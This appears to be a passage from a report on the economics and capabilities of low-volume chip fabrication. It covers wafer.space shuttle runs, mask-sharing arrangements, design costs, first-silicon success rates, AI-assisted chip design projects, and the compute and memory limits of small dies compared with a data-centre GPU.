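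A rough budget shows that the price is plausible. A 180 nm mask set probably costs less than the $150,000 that the Paul Scherrer Institute gives for 110 nm. wafer.space charged its first customers $2,000 for a whole uncut wafer, according to Crowd Supply's *wafer.space GF180MCU Run 1* (2025), the crowdfunding page for that run. If GlobalFoundries charges wafer.space about the same per wafer, 25 wafers and a $150,000 mask set cost $200,000. Selling 36 places at $7,000 brings in $252,000, which leaves about $1,440 per place for cutting, sorting, shipping and staff. wafer.space would need to sell 29 of the 36 places to pay for the masks and wafers.

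Metacast's *Building wafer.space with Tim Ansell* (2025) puts the cost of a SkyWater run at $200,000–300,000 and describes the GlobalFoundries process as much cheaper, so the real margin may be wider.

The company also saves money by offering little else. It doesn't help with design, test the chips or supply ordinary plastic packages. Software checks the layouts, and a robot picks each die off the cut wafer for inspection and puts it on a reel (Ansell, 2026, *Die Sorting with Robots*).

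Customers may keep their designs private, although the process design kit is open. Ansell told Circuit Digest that customers need only $7,000 and don't have to convince a foundry that their idea is worth its time. wafer.space offers a thousand copies of an unpublished design, which Tiny Tapeout and Google's free runs did not.

### What the first runs delivered

The first run was full, and the designers of 29 projects published their files, according to Crowd Supply's *GF180MCU Run 3*. These projects include a processor that can run Linux, a replacement for the 1970s Z80 processor, and a chip with 14 analog circuits, each drawn by a different beginner in Japan.

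The crowdfunding campaign raised $55,500, enough for at most seven places. The other customers must have ordered another way, so the campaign's total is a poor measure of demand.

Delivery was late, though by less than Ansell's announcement of 28 May 2026 suggests. wafer.space had planned to ship the dies on 15 March. *Wafers received, sorting robot progress* (W and Ansell, 2026) reported on 19 April that the cut wafers had arrived and that the first dies would go out that week, about five weeks behind schedule and 20 weeks after the deadline for designs. According to Ansell, every customer should have received some samples by the time of the May announcement.

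At least some of the chips work. Tiny Tapeout has confirmed that its own does, and *You Can Make A Microprocessor That's All Your Own* (List, 2026) describes a home-designed processor running simple programs on a breadboard. But wafer.space doesn't test the dies, so customers have to find out for themselves how many of the thousand work.

The second run took orders until 30 June 2026. Because its submission website was late, wafer.space gave designers two more weeks to finish (Ansell, 2026, *Run 2 Deadline Update and Reminder*). The third run takes orders until 9 December and designs until 16 December, with delivery due between April and June 2027.

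A customer who sells all their chips has to buy another place on a later run and wait several months. Later runs aren't guaranteed. Ansell has taken no outside investment, so wafer.space can't close because of a failed funding round, as efabless did, but he told Circuit Digest that he can't continue without enough customers.

A thousand chips is a sensible quantity for some products. Ansell's example is a replacement for an old computer part that now sells for $150. Someone who made a new version for $7,000 would recover that by selling 70 of them at $100, not counting packaging and the designer's own time.

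### Multi-level masks and engineering runs

A customer who needs a private run can save on mask plates with a multi-level mask (MLM) run, in which each plate holds the patterns for several layers. The machine prints one layer at a time and covers the rest of the plate. Nothelfer (2010) presented plates with two or four layers as an answer to the rising cost of masks.

With four layers on a plate, each exposure covers only about a quarter of the usual area, so the machine needs about four times as many exposures per wafer and each wafer costs more. The extra cost is minor for a handful of wafers but becomes significant over hundreds. Europractice offers MLM runs on three of X-FAB's processes if the scheduled shuttle is cancelled.

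In an engineering run, the customer pays for a full mask set and fills the whole exposure field with its own designs. If the chips work, the customer can use the same masks for production. Such a run is sometimes mandatory before production, as in the Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Prototype Runs*, which describes how this US government office bought chips from GlobalFoundries in the 2010s. Under those terms, the customer paid the full cost and received at least two wafers.

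Public prices are rare. One source is *TSMC 130 nm status* (2026), a July presentation by OMEGA, a French laboratory that designs chips for particle detectors. It lists about $300,000 for an engineering run at TSMC's 130 nm node and $750,000 at 65 nm, and apparently $300,000 for UMC's 110 nm process. The 110 nm price is $150,000 higher than the Paul Scherrer Institute's figure for the masks alone, and the 65 nm price is $250,000 higher. The difference would cover the first wafers and the foundry's work, though the two institutes may also have received different quotes.

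Several customers can share an engineering run if they organise it themselves. OMEGA turned to engineering runs when TSMC stopped its 130 nm shuttles in early 2026, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, proposed that physicists share them. Unlike customers on a public shuttle, research groups that know each other can agree in advance how to divide the wafers and whether to order more.

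### When a private mask set pays

Once a company has its own masks, it can order wafers without waiting for other customers. The cost of *N* working chips is

*C(N)* = *M* + *w* × (*N* ÷ *g*, rounded up to whole wafers)

where *M* is the cost of the masks, *w* is the price of a wafer and *g* is the number of working dies on each wafer. Some published prices have this structure. The Norwegian institute SINTEF, which makes miniature mechanical devices on silicon, charges €52,000 for three wafers and €114,500 for twelve on Europractice's list. That works out at a fixed cost of about €31,000 plus €6,900 per wafer.

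The number of working dies depends on the wafer's diameter *d*, the area of the die *A* and the yield *Y*:

*g* = *Y* × [π*d*² ÷ 4*A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)]

The first term in the brackets divides the wafer area by the die area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

The next table gives the assumptions for a 20 mm² design at 180 nm. There is no public quote for a mask set at this node, so the calculation uses the 110 nm quote.

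| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer diameter | 200 mm | Common size for 180 nm |
| Complete dies per wafer | 1,471 | Formula above |
| Yield | 90% | Assumption |
| Working dies per wafer | 1,324 | 90% of 1,471 |
| Mask set | $150,000 | Paul Scherrer Institute, for 110 nm |
| Wafer | $2,000 | wafer.space's price for an uncut wafer |
| Smallest first order | 6 wafers | Fraunhofer IIS, for an engineering run |
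| Place on a shared run | $8,000 for 1,000 dies, of which 900 work | wafer.space's standard price |

A yield of 90% corresponds to about one fatal flaw in every 2 cm² of silicon, if the flaws fall at random. The calculation leaves out design work and assumes that the first version of the chip works.

| Working chips | Cost on shared runs | Per chip | Cost with private masks | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
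| 50 | $8,000 | $160 | $162,000 | $3,240 |
| 1,000 | $16,000 | $16 | $162,000 | $162 |
| 100,000 | $896,000 | $8.96 | $302,000 | $3.02 |
| 1,000,000 | $8.9 million | $8.90 | $1.66 million | $1.66 |

A customer who needs 50 chips pays for a thousand dies and has about 850 working ones left over. This is still cheaper than buying 50 dies from X-FAB, which would cost at least €17,820. A customer who needs a thousand working chips must buy two places, because one supplies only about 900. Accepting 900 instead would save $8,000.

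A hundred thousand chips would take 112 places, or about three complete runs. wafer.space has been holding about two runs a year, so the order would fill every place for about a year and a half. With private masks, the same order would need 76 wafers, or about three production lots.

The break-even volume is the cost of the masks divided by the amount they save on each chip:

*N*\* = *M* ÷ (shared price per working chip − wafer cost per working chip)

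On a shared run, each working chip costs $8,000 ÷ 900 = $8.89. With private masks, the wafer cost per working chip is $2,000 ÷ 1,324 = $1.51. The saving is $7.38 per chip, which covers the cost of the masks after about 20,000 chips.

The break-even volume depends most on the price of the masks. At $300,000, OMEGA's figure for a whole engineering run, it is about 40,000 chips. The price of wafers has less effect on the break-even volume. A wafer of this size costs $5,000 in an old example from University of Cambridge lecture notes, which would raise the volume to about 29,000. But at a million chips, the higher wafer price would more than double the cost of each chip, to $3.93.

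Before wafer.space, a private mask set became the cheaper option at much lower volumes. A customer who orders 20 mm² from X-FAB and buys all 50 extra dies pays at least €19,070 for about 90 working chips, or €212 each. At one dollar to the euro, nine such orders would cost more than a private run but supply only about 800 chips. Such a customer had no cheap way to make 1,000 to 20,000 chips, the range many small firms need.

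An MLM run might lower the threshold again. If the plates cost a quarter as much ($37,500) and the slower printing doubles the price of a wafer to $4,000, an MLM run would be cheaper than wafer.space from about 6,400 chips, and a full mask set would become cheaper than the MLM run only at about 75,000. These figures are illustrative. A foundry that sells MLM runs for prototypes might also refuse to use the plates for production.

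### Packaging and testing

Most buyers can't use bare dies, since a hobbyist can't solder one to a circuit board. wafer.space will glue each die to a small board, connect it with fine wires and cover it with epoxy. This chip-on-board packaging costs $1,500 for a thousand dies, or $1.50 each. According to Metacast, standard packaging houses commonly charge about $7 per chip and typically take three months, while circuit-board manufacturers can sometimes do the work in three days.

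The cheapest way to test a small batch is by hand, with a test board. At two minutes a chip, a thousand chips take 33 hours, which a founder or a student can manage. A hundred thousand would take more than 3,300 hours, so a larger producer has the further one-time costs of an automatic tester, a program for it and a set of fine needles to touch the contacts on the wafer. At an illustrative $100 an hour and ten seconds a chip, the machine then adds only about 28 cents per chip.

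Testing on the wafer also saves packages. At a yield of 90%, a company that packages every chip before testing throws away one package in ten. With $1.50 packages, that adds 17 cents to each working chip, but with $7 packages it adds 78 cents.

The next table adds these costs to the cost of the cheaper route at each volume. The figures for smaller orders use wafer.space's chip-on-board price and leave out the buyer's time for testing. The figures for larger orders assume $2 per chip for packaging and testing together.

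| Working chips | Route | Silicon | Packaging and testing | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One shared place | $8,000 | $1,500 | $190 |
| 1,000 | Two shared places | $16,000 | $3,000 | $19 |
| 100,000 | Private masks | $302,000 | $200,000 | about $5 |
| 1,000,000 | Private masks | $1.66 million | $2 million | $3.66 |

At a million chips, packaging and testing cost more than the silicon, and the masks add only 15 cents to each chip. If packages still cost $7 each, they would cost about four times as much as the silicon, although a customer ordering a million could probably negotiate a lower price.

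### Sharing another company's masks

At newer nodes, masks cost too much for most small firms, even when the chip could sell well. The American hardware designer Andrew Huang, known as bunnie, found a way to make the Baochip-1x without paying for masks. It is a general-purpose processor chip with security features, made by TSMC at 22 nm. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* describes how Huang "hitchhiked" on a chip owned by another company, Crossbar.

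Crossbar was designing a security chip and wanted advice on publishing parts of the design. Huang agreed to help on condition that he could add a processor of his choice and sell a version of the chip under his own brand. The processor fitted into unused space because memory and the circuits for outside connections take up most of such a chip, and the main processor only a few per cent. Huang also promised that Crossbar could switch his processor off if it failed, with little effect on the rest of the chip.

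Crossbar and Baochip, Huang's company, sell the same die. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* explains that Crossbar paid for the masks and that Baochip buys its wafers through Crossbar. A permanent setting made during wafer testing turns off Crossbar's features in the chips meant for Baochip, so some of their silicon is unused. Manufacturers often disable features this way to sell several products from one mask set.

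With this practice, two chips made from the same masks can have different functions. An authority checking for a required on-chip control would therefore have to examine both the layout and how the manufacturer configured each product.

Huang did not have to pay for a mask set, which would probably have cost at least $1.2 million. The Paul Scherrer Institute gives that figure for a 28 nm set, and a 22 nm set is unlikely to be cheaper. Huang raised no venture capital, and the crowdfunding campaign for the first boards brought in $37,038, about 3% of that amount. Boards were priced at $9.50 each or $899 per hundred, so the campaign sold at most about 4,100. Spreading $1.2 million across that many boards would have added nearly $300 to the cost of each.

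Huang first gave away hundreds of samples that he had tested by hand. Two production wafers, tested automatically, were then expected to supply a few thousand chips. The chips are made with Crossbar's production masks rather than a shuttle's, so Huang says the supply chain could deliver millions if there were enough demand.

Money and packaging were the next limits. Huang named a lack of capital as one reason more stock would not be ready until late 2026. In March, *Our Campaign Ends Soon!* (bunnie, 2026) told buyers that only a few hundred boards were left and that public sales would not resume before the autumn. By late May, the chips were running about a month late. *Late-May Backer News* (bunnie, 2026) attributed the delay to demand from AI companies, which had overloaded the firms that test and package chips. The wafers had to go back and forth between two of these firms, and each time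 they waited about a week before anyone unpacked them.

Few designers could copy the arrangement, because Huang had something Crossbar wanted, experience designing chips, and a processor that already worked in an earlier product. Baochip also depended on Crossbar, which decided when to revise the chip. The revised version fixed critical problems in Crossbar's product that did not affect Baochip's. Baochip shipped mostly the older version to its first customers because the new one might not reach full production until much later in 2026.

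## Design work, tools and failed first attempts

Huang already had a processor to put on Crossbar's chip. A designer without one has to create or buy one, and a foundry's listed prices don't include that cost.

*Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe* (Krupp, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of commercial tools and a production-ready design at $5 million for a 130 nm chip and $725 million for a 2 nm chip. The Danish class's place on a 130 nm run cost less than a three-hundredth of that $5 million. But the students used free software and worked for course credit, and nobody has to sell or support their chip.

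### Engineers' time

According to Krupp and colleagues, one line of RTL typically produces 5 to 20 gates. A 10 mm² chip at 180 nm has room for about 285,000 gates, which would take 14,000 to 57,000 lines if the designer wrote every part separately. The same area at 16 nm holds about 30 million gates and would take 1.5 to 6 million lines. No small team writes that much code, so small teams repeat one block many times, reuse published circuits or buy blocks from other companies.

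The Danish course gives a rough idea of the labour needed at 130 nm. If its twenty students each worked 140 hours, about the load of a five-credit European course, they spent 2,800 hours in total, or 20 months of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $150,000 a year for salary and overheads, that labour would cost $250,000, more than fifteen times the price of a place on the shuttle.

Professionals would work faster, but these students had already taken two semesters of digital electronics and built a processor on an FPGA. The university had also made a test chip to try out the tools. Pezzarossa and colleagues recommend that an experienced researcher or staff member take charge of combining the parts and meeting the foundry's deadline.

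### Software and the blocks that open kits lack

Krupp and colleagues say that chips designed with free software are still worse than those designed with commercial tools in speed, power or area. At 28 nm and 16 nm, where foundries offer no open design kit, designers normally use commercial software, and its sellers negotiate prices privately.

After a group buys the software, someone has to configure it for the foundry's process and write scripts that connect the programs. Some process design kits must stay on isolated computers in secure rooms. Krupp and colleagues also report that foundries expect universities to have completed chips at several earlier nodes before using a recent one. A newcomer may therefore have to pay for chips at older nodes first.

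The open kits include ready-made logic gates, input-output pads and small memories. Designers can generate larger memories with free software such as OpenRAM, which the Danish students used. But the kits have no interface for DDR memory, the standard fast memory in computers, or for high-speed serial links such as PCI Express. These interfaces need analog circuits that align signals to within a fraction of a nanosecond, so copying the RTL from another process isn't enough. Companies sell these interfaces already tuned for a particular foundry and node.

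The missing memory interface matters most for a computing chip. A chip running an ordinary language model has to read all the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, for each word or part of a word it produces. A billion one-byte weights take up a gigabyte. If all 38 connections on efabless's Caravel frame took in data at SkyWater's limit of 66 MHz, the chip would receive about 310 megabytes a second and need more than three seconds per word, however many arithmetic circuits it had. A common DDR4 memory module delivers 25.6 gigabytes a second, about 80 times as much, and matching it would take around 3,100 of SkyWater's pins.

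The next table gives rough cost ranges for a firm designing a 10 mm² digital chip. The prices for shuttle places come from wafer.space, ChipFoundry and Muse. The other figures are assumptions, with labour costed at $150,000 per person-year.

| Cost | 180 or 130 nm, free tools | 28 or 16 nm, commercial tools |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | 0.5–3 person-years, $75,000–450,000 | 5–20 person-years, $750,000–3 million |
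| Design software | None | $250,000–1 million |
| Licensed blocks | None | $250,000–2 million |
| One place on a shared run | $5,000–15,000 | $138,000–230,000 |
| Total | $80,000–465,000 | $1.4–6.2 million |

The figures in the right-hand column could easily be too low for a commercial product. The 45 nm example in the Cambridge lecture notes includes $5.25 million for wages alone. Universities can spend much less because they have student labour and academic licences. Pezzarossa and colleagues describe a course at KTH in Stockholm whose students took a design through to submission on GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process. A hobbyist at 180 nm pays only for a place on the shuttle, packaging and a circuit board, but spends months of evenings on the work.

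### How often the first chip works

Verification, or checking a design before manufacture, takes about half of project time, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. The study summarises a survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells verification software.

Few first chips are ready for production. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* from Siemens reports first-silicon success for only 5% of respondents working on custom chips, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey included 320 people working on custom chips, so if nearly all of them answered this question, 5% is about 16 people.

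The rate of first-time silicon success was historically around 30% and had fallen to 24% by the survey before 2024, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Part of the drop from 24% to 14% may come from a change in who answered. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that Siemens found respondents through industry lists until 2022 and has used a sample provider since 2024. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, so a change in respondents is less likely to explain the latest fall.

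*Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, from Siemens' Verification Academy, points to faults that appear only when hardware, firmware and power management work together, rather than to a single cause. These faults appear even though each part has passed its own tests.

The 5% figure probably understates a small designer's chances. The sample leans towards processors and AI accelerators, which are far more complicated than a student's 130 nm circuit. The survey's standard for success is also high, because a chip that fails as a product can still be good enough for a prototype. Many of efabless's faulty Caravel chips worked after calibration.

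But small designs can be riskier than large ones. In the 2014 survey, 27% of designs under 5 million gates worked first time, compared with 34% of those over 80 million. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015) notes that the smaller projects used fewer modern verification methods and had fewer verification engineers per designer. Inexperience seems to hurt too. In the 2024 data, the decline in first-time success was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and had begun designing their own, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

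### The price of trying again

A company with its own masks can sometimes repair a fault by replacing only the plates for the metal wiring. A customer on a shared run has to buy a new place and wait for the next date. If the original design costs *D*, each run costs *F* and each repair costs *R*, a project that needs *k* attempts costs

*C(k)* = *D* + *kF* + (*k* − 1)*R*

If a run takes *t* months and a repair takes *r* months, working chips arrive

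*T(k)* = *kt* + (*k* − 1)*r*

months after the first order. The table assumes six months for each run, close to the times at wafer.space and on TSMC's shared runs, and two months to find and fix a fault. It leaves out the original design.

The 180 nm figures are based on a $5,000 half slot at wafer.space and $1,500 for packaging. The 28 nm figures are based on 10 mm² at Muse's price, without packaging. The firms use two engineers for repairs at 180 nm and six at 28 nm.

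| Attempts | Months to working chips | Hobbyist, 180 nm | Small firm, 180 nm | Firm, 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $6,500 | $6,500 | $138,000 |
| 2 | 14 | $13,000 | $63,000 | $426,000 |
| 3 | 22 | $19,500 | $119,500 | $714,000 |
| 4 | 30 | $26,000 | $176,000 | $1.0 million |

The hobbyist loses mostly time when a chip fails, while the 28 nm firm loses $288,000. The firm loses more if its engineers have no other work during manufacture, since six engineers cost $75,000 a month.

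The expected number of attempts depends on two probabilities. If the first chip works with probability *p*₁ and each repaired version with probability *p*₂, the average is

*E[k]* = 1 + (1 − *p*₁) ÷ *p*₂

Suppose 60% of repaired chips work. If 5% of first chips work, as in the survey, a project needs 2.6 attempts on average, and the 28 nm firm spends about $594,000 over 19 months. At the historical rate of 30%, it needs 2.2 attempts, $474,000 and 15 months. The fall in first-time success therefore raises the firm's spending by only about a quarter if repairs usually work. If only 30% of repaired chips work, the firm starting from 5% needs 4.2 attempts and 31 months. A team therefore gains a lot by using its first chip to find every fault it can, instead of rushing to fix the first fault for the next deadline.

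### What AI has changed

Language models have been writing circuits for shared runs since 2023. That year, Blocklove, Garg and colleagues sent a SkyWater shuttle a processor with code written entirely by AI (*Chip-Chat*). Tomlinson, Li and Andreou (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write the code for a Tiny Tapeout array of artificial neurons, but wrote the tests themselves (*Designing Silicon Brains using LLM*).

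The best measurements on a finished chip come from an automatic design method that didn't use a chatbot. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) reports a manufactured processor that ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s.

By late 2026, AI agents could carry a design much further without help. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave their system a written description of a small computer with a processor, memory and several peripherals. Over 16 sessions, with no human intervention after the start, the agents wrote the RTL and tests, fixed 12 recorded problems and adjusted the free layout software until the design passed its timing and layout checks. The 1.8-volt supply suggests an old node such as 130 or 180 nm. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet.

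The company Verkor reports an even quicker result. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say their agent turned a 219-word document into a processor layout in 12 hours. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the company describes an accelerator for running language models that took about 80 hours. It also concedes that the first version had trouble with timing and needed very precise instructions, and mentions an objection from others in the industry that the underlying models' training data may have included published processors of the same type. Both papers are the company's accounts of its own product, and they describe layouts, not working chips.

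A student competition gives a better idea of the barrier that remains for beginners. Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues (2026) report in *From Prompts to Silicon* that 604 people entered that year, more than two-thirds of whom had never used Verilog. Entrants used language models to write the circuits, with help from mentors. Of 108 teams, 22 finished. Eleven designs went to ChipFoundry for manufacture, but mentors and professional engineers had finalised nine of them. There was no comparison group, so the effect of the language models cannot be separated from that of the mentors and templates.

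*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains a more detailed record, covering 232 tasks in building an encryption circuit on an FPGA, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8. The AI succeeded at 85% of documentation tasks and five of the seven RTL tasks, but at only about half of the tasks that involved fitting the circuit to the device or getting the hardware to run. A person reviewed everything before use, and about half of the tracked outputs needed correction.

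The finished circuit worked, but the full set of standard tests had missed one fault, which appeared only when the team ran large numbers of random cases on the hardware. Because the circuit was on an FPGA, the team could load a corrected version. Fixing the same fault in a custom chip would have required another fabrication run.

Newer models have replaced those in Park's record, but people still direct the work in recent projects. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), which used Claude Opus 5.5 among other models, a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop.

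The table separates measured hardware from layouts.

| Project | Process or size | Speed | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* | Custom processor | 300 MHz | Manufactured and measured |
| Park and colleagues | FPGA | 125 MHz for the main circuit | Measured on the FPGA |
| Blocklove and colleagues | SkyWater 130 nm | Not compared | Manufactured |
| Mirfasihi and colleagues, two winning designs | SkyWater 130 nm, 0.04 and 0.15 mm² | 71 and 57 MHz, estimated | Sent for manufacture |
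| Wang and colleagues | 5.42 mm² | 25 MHz target | Layout passed checks |
| Krishna and colleagues | 0.005 mm² | 1.48 GHz, estimated | Layout, company report |

Large software companies make bolder claims. Synopsys reports that AI made one selected task, producing checked RTL, up to 50 times faster. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, warns that such figures don't measure the time to deliver a whole chip, because a faster first draft can create more work for the people and programs that check it. Most firms still use AI in only parts of the process. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of respondents say they use it beyond trials, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated into verification.

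Checking also has the weakest measured results. In a test on 83 designs, the formal checks that ChipOmni generated caught only 18% of planted faults, up from 10% for the language model alone.

That weakness limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a project needs 12 months of design, two runs of six months each and a two-month repair, or 26 months in total. If AI cuts the design to three months and the repair to two weeks, the project still takes 15.5 months, 12 of them spent waiting for chips. If the first chip also worked, the project would need no repair or second run and would take nine months.

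## How much computing these chips can do

The node determines how much circuitry fits on the area a designer can afford, and how fast it runs. Zero ASIC's *Silicon Compiler Dashboard* lists results for the same circuits, run through the same free design software at several nodes. One circuit encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher. On GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process, it takes up 1.14 mm² and could run at 58.5 MHz. In an academic model of a 7 nm process, it takes up 0.0033 mm² and could run at about 800 MHz. A square millimetre could therefore do nearly 5,000 times as much encryption at 7 nm as at 180 nm. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the figures are software estimates and no factory uses the model process.

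### Density, memory, speed and energy by node

Finished chips are a better guide. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026), a thesis from ETH Zurich, gives the area, gate count and clock speed of research chips made in processes from 130 nm to 12 nm. The gate counts include memory, which is counted as the number of gates that would fill the same area.

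| Node | Gates per mm² | Memory per mm² | Clock | Energy to switch an inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 17,000 | 16 KB | 15–70 MHz | about 16 fJ |
| 130 nm | 50,000–79,000 | 31 KB | 60–80 MHz | 5.2 fJ |
| 65 nm | 350,000–500,000 | 140 KB | 200–325 MHz | about 1.8 fJ |
| 28 nm | about 1.8 million | 590 KB | about 500 MHz | about 0.6 fJ |
| 16 nm | 4.4 million | 1.1 MB | 600 MHz | 0.18 fJ |

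The gate counts and clock speeds at 130, 65 and 16 nm come from the ETH chips. The 28 nm values are interpolated. One ETH chip at 22 nm holds 3.8 million gates per mm², so the 28 nm density estimate may be too low.

The 180 nm density assumes that gates from GlobalFoundries' open library fill 60% of the area. Other libraries are denser. *Selection of standard cell library densities*, a table from 2007, lists roughly 40,000 to 110,000 gates per mm² at 180 nm and 110,000 to 260,000 at 130 nm, with no space left for wiring. The clock range comes from Zero ASIC's larger circuits.

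The memory column is an estimate based on typical sizes of a one-bit storage cell, which shrinks from about 4.65 µm² at 180 nm to 0.07 µm² at 16 nm. It assumes these cells fill 60% of a memory block. Open processes can fall well short of the estimated density. In Basilisk, a processor on IHP's open 130 nm process, a 64 KB cache takes an eighth of the core, which works out to about 15 KB per mm².

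In *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, Fieldhouse and Tang (2026) use simulated energy values for an inverter, the simplest logic gate. These are 5.20 femtojoules (fJ, millionths of a billionth of a joule) at 130 nm and 0.179 fJ at 16 nm, a 29-fold difference. The inverter's delay falls less, from 34.7 to 6.12 picoseconds.

The other energy figures are calculated by scaling the 130 nm value by feature size and by the square of the supply voltage. Europractice lists 1.2 volts for a 130 nm process at TSMC, 0.9 for 28 nm and 0.8 for 16 nm. The assumed voltage for the 180 nm row is 1.8 volts. At 5 volts, which GlobalFoundries' open library supports, each switch would use nearly eight times as much energy.

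### What research groups have measured

Small groups have made working processors on open processes. *HyperCroc* (2026) reports that MLEM, a 130 nm microcontroller with 24 KB of memory, ran at 72 MHz. The chip measures 5 mm².

Basilisk is much larger, at 34 mm², and can run Linux. Sauter, Benz and colleagues designed it entirely with free tools (*Basilisk*, 2025). The chip reached 62 MHz at its normal voltage and 102 MHz at a higher one.

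Neural-network accelerators on open processes are less advanced, and their published speeds are mostly design figures rather than measurements. Tiny Tapeout's *2x2 Systolic array with DFT and bfloat16* describes four multipliers for 16-bit numbers, which could do 200 million operations a second at 100 MHz. According to the design's notes, the chip's outputs might not keep up at that speed. Tiny Tapeout's *Sky TPU 3x3* has nine multipliers for 4-bit numbers and a target of 83 MHz, or about 1.5 billion operations a second. Its designer has run a two-layer network on it, but only in simulation.

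University groups have measured far faster accelerators at 65 nm and below. The best-known early example is Eyeriss, which MIT researchers presented in 2016. A comparison in *High Utilization Energy-Aware Real-Time Inference Deep Convolutional Neural Network Accelerator* (2025) lists what appears to be Eyeriss, with 168 multipliers and 181.5 KB of memory. At 200 MHz, the multipliers could do 67 billion operations a second.

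| Chip | Node and area | Precision | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeriss | 65 nm, 12.25 mm² | 16-bit | 67 billion operations/s at peak | 278 mW |
| Maestro | 65 nm, 12 mm² | 16- to 32-bit | 19.8 billion operations/s | up to 212 mW |
| PiC-BNN | 65 nm, 0.87 mm² | 1-bit | 560,000 images/s | 0.8 mW |
| AIA | 16 nm, 4 mm² | Random sampling | 1.28 billion samples/s | about 0.1 W, estimated |

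*Maestro* (2025) has a lower reported speed than Eyeriss but handles floating-point numbers, which it needs to process ultrasound signals. *PiC-BNN* (2026) stores each weight as a single bit and does its calculations inside the memory, which saves the energy of moving data.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) built the chip described in *AIA* for models that reason with probabilities by drawing millions of random samples. It is up to six times as fast as the previous best chip for this task, and at 4 mm² it is no larger than the minimum area on Intel's 16 nm process.

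*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports that a larger chip, made at 22 nm, used 152 cores to perform 4.56 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 78% of the theoretical peak. All the data stayed inside the chip during the measurement.

### A batch of dies against one data-centre chip

Many neural networks can run on 8-bit numbers, so the comparison uses 8-bit operations. The basic circuit does two operations: it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Tiny Tapeout's *Reconfigurable mixed-precision 2x2 systolic MAC array* fits four of these circuits, apparently for 4-bit numbers, into a tile of about 1,000 gates. An 8-bit multiplier needs roughly four times as many gates as a 4-bit one, so 1,000 gates is a reasonable estimate for each 8-bit circuit.

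The peak speed of a batch is then

*P* = 2 × *n* × *f* × (*A* × *D* × *s* ÷ 1,000)

where *n* is the number of working dies, *f* the clock speed, *A* the area of each die, *D* the gates per mm² and *s* the share of the area that holds multipliers. The table sets *s* at a quarter, close to the share in Google's first TPU, a 28 nm data-centre chip from 2015. Memory, control circuits and connections need the rest.

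wafer.space offers 12.9 mm² inside the standard pad ring of a full place. The 28 nm dies measure 10 mm². The yardstick is the plug-in version of Nvidia's H100, which the company rates at about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

| Batch | Clock | Multipliers per die | Peak of the batch | Share of one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wafer.space dies, 900 working | 50 MHz | 55 | 5 trillion operations/s | 0.3% |
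| 40 working dies at 28 nm | 500 MHz | 4,500 | 180 trillion operations/s | 12% |

Forty small 28 nm dies would together be 36 times as fast as the whole batch from one place on a wafer.space run. A full run, with all 36 places and more than 32,000 working dies, would only match the forty.

The 28 nm result is probably too high. Google's TPU performed up to 92 trillion operations a second on a die of at most 331 mm². At the same speed per mm², 40 dies of 10 mm² would reach about 110 trillion operations a second, or 7% of an H100. But a $138,000 order from Muse buys 100 dies of this size. If they all worked, the table's estimate would rise to 30%.

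The shares also depend on how much of the chip area goes to multipliers. Filling all of it with multipliers would raise the shares to 1.3% and 48%, but leave no room to store data. The H100 dates from 2022, and Nvidia rates the later B200 at about three times its speed. Using the B200 for comparison would cut every share by about two-thirds.

### Memory, links and electricity

Peak speed assumes that data arrives as fast as the multipliers can use it, and neither batch has enough memory for that with a large model. A wafer.space die containing only memory could store about 200 KB, and 900 of them would store 190 MB. The open kit's small memory blocks would lower that total. Forty 28 nm dies would store about 240 MB. A language model with a billion one-byte weights needs a gigabyte, far more than either batch could store.

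The weights therefore have to be stored in separate memory chips. Basilisk's interface to such chips carries at most 124 megabytes a second, so reading a gigabyte takes eight seconds. *HyperCroc* describes a faster design with a target of 800 megabytes a second and room for 512 megabytes. A billion-weight model would just fit if each weight took half a byte, and reading the weights would take at least 0.6 seconds per word. *NeuraChip* (2024) lists 2 terabytes a second for the H100, enough to read the same weights in a quarter of a millisecond.

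If each of the 900 dies had its own memory, together they could read 720 gigabytes a second at HyperCroc's target speed, about a third of the H100's rate. But the dies would also have to exchange results. Basilisk's link to other chips carries 62 megabits a second, so passing 2,000 bytes to the next die takes about a quarter of a millisecond. If a word's calculation had to pass through all 900 dies in turn, the links alone would take nearly a quarter of a second, and most dies would be idle during that time.

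Electricity is the other large cost. *Design and Development of a Neuromorphic Silicon Suite* (Kumaresan and Sivasubramani, 2026) estimates that a circuit filling one 0.018 mm² SkyWater tile uses 0.64 to 0.70 milliwatts at 50 MHz, or about 37 milliwatts per mm². If only voltage changed the power used per mm², a wafer.space die would need about 1.6 watts at 3.3 volts and 3.7 watts at 5 volts. The 900 dies would then need 1.4 to 3.3 kilowatts, compared with 300 watts for the H100.

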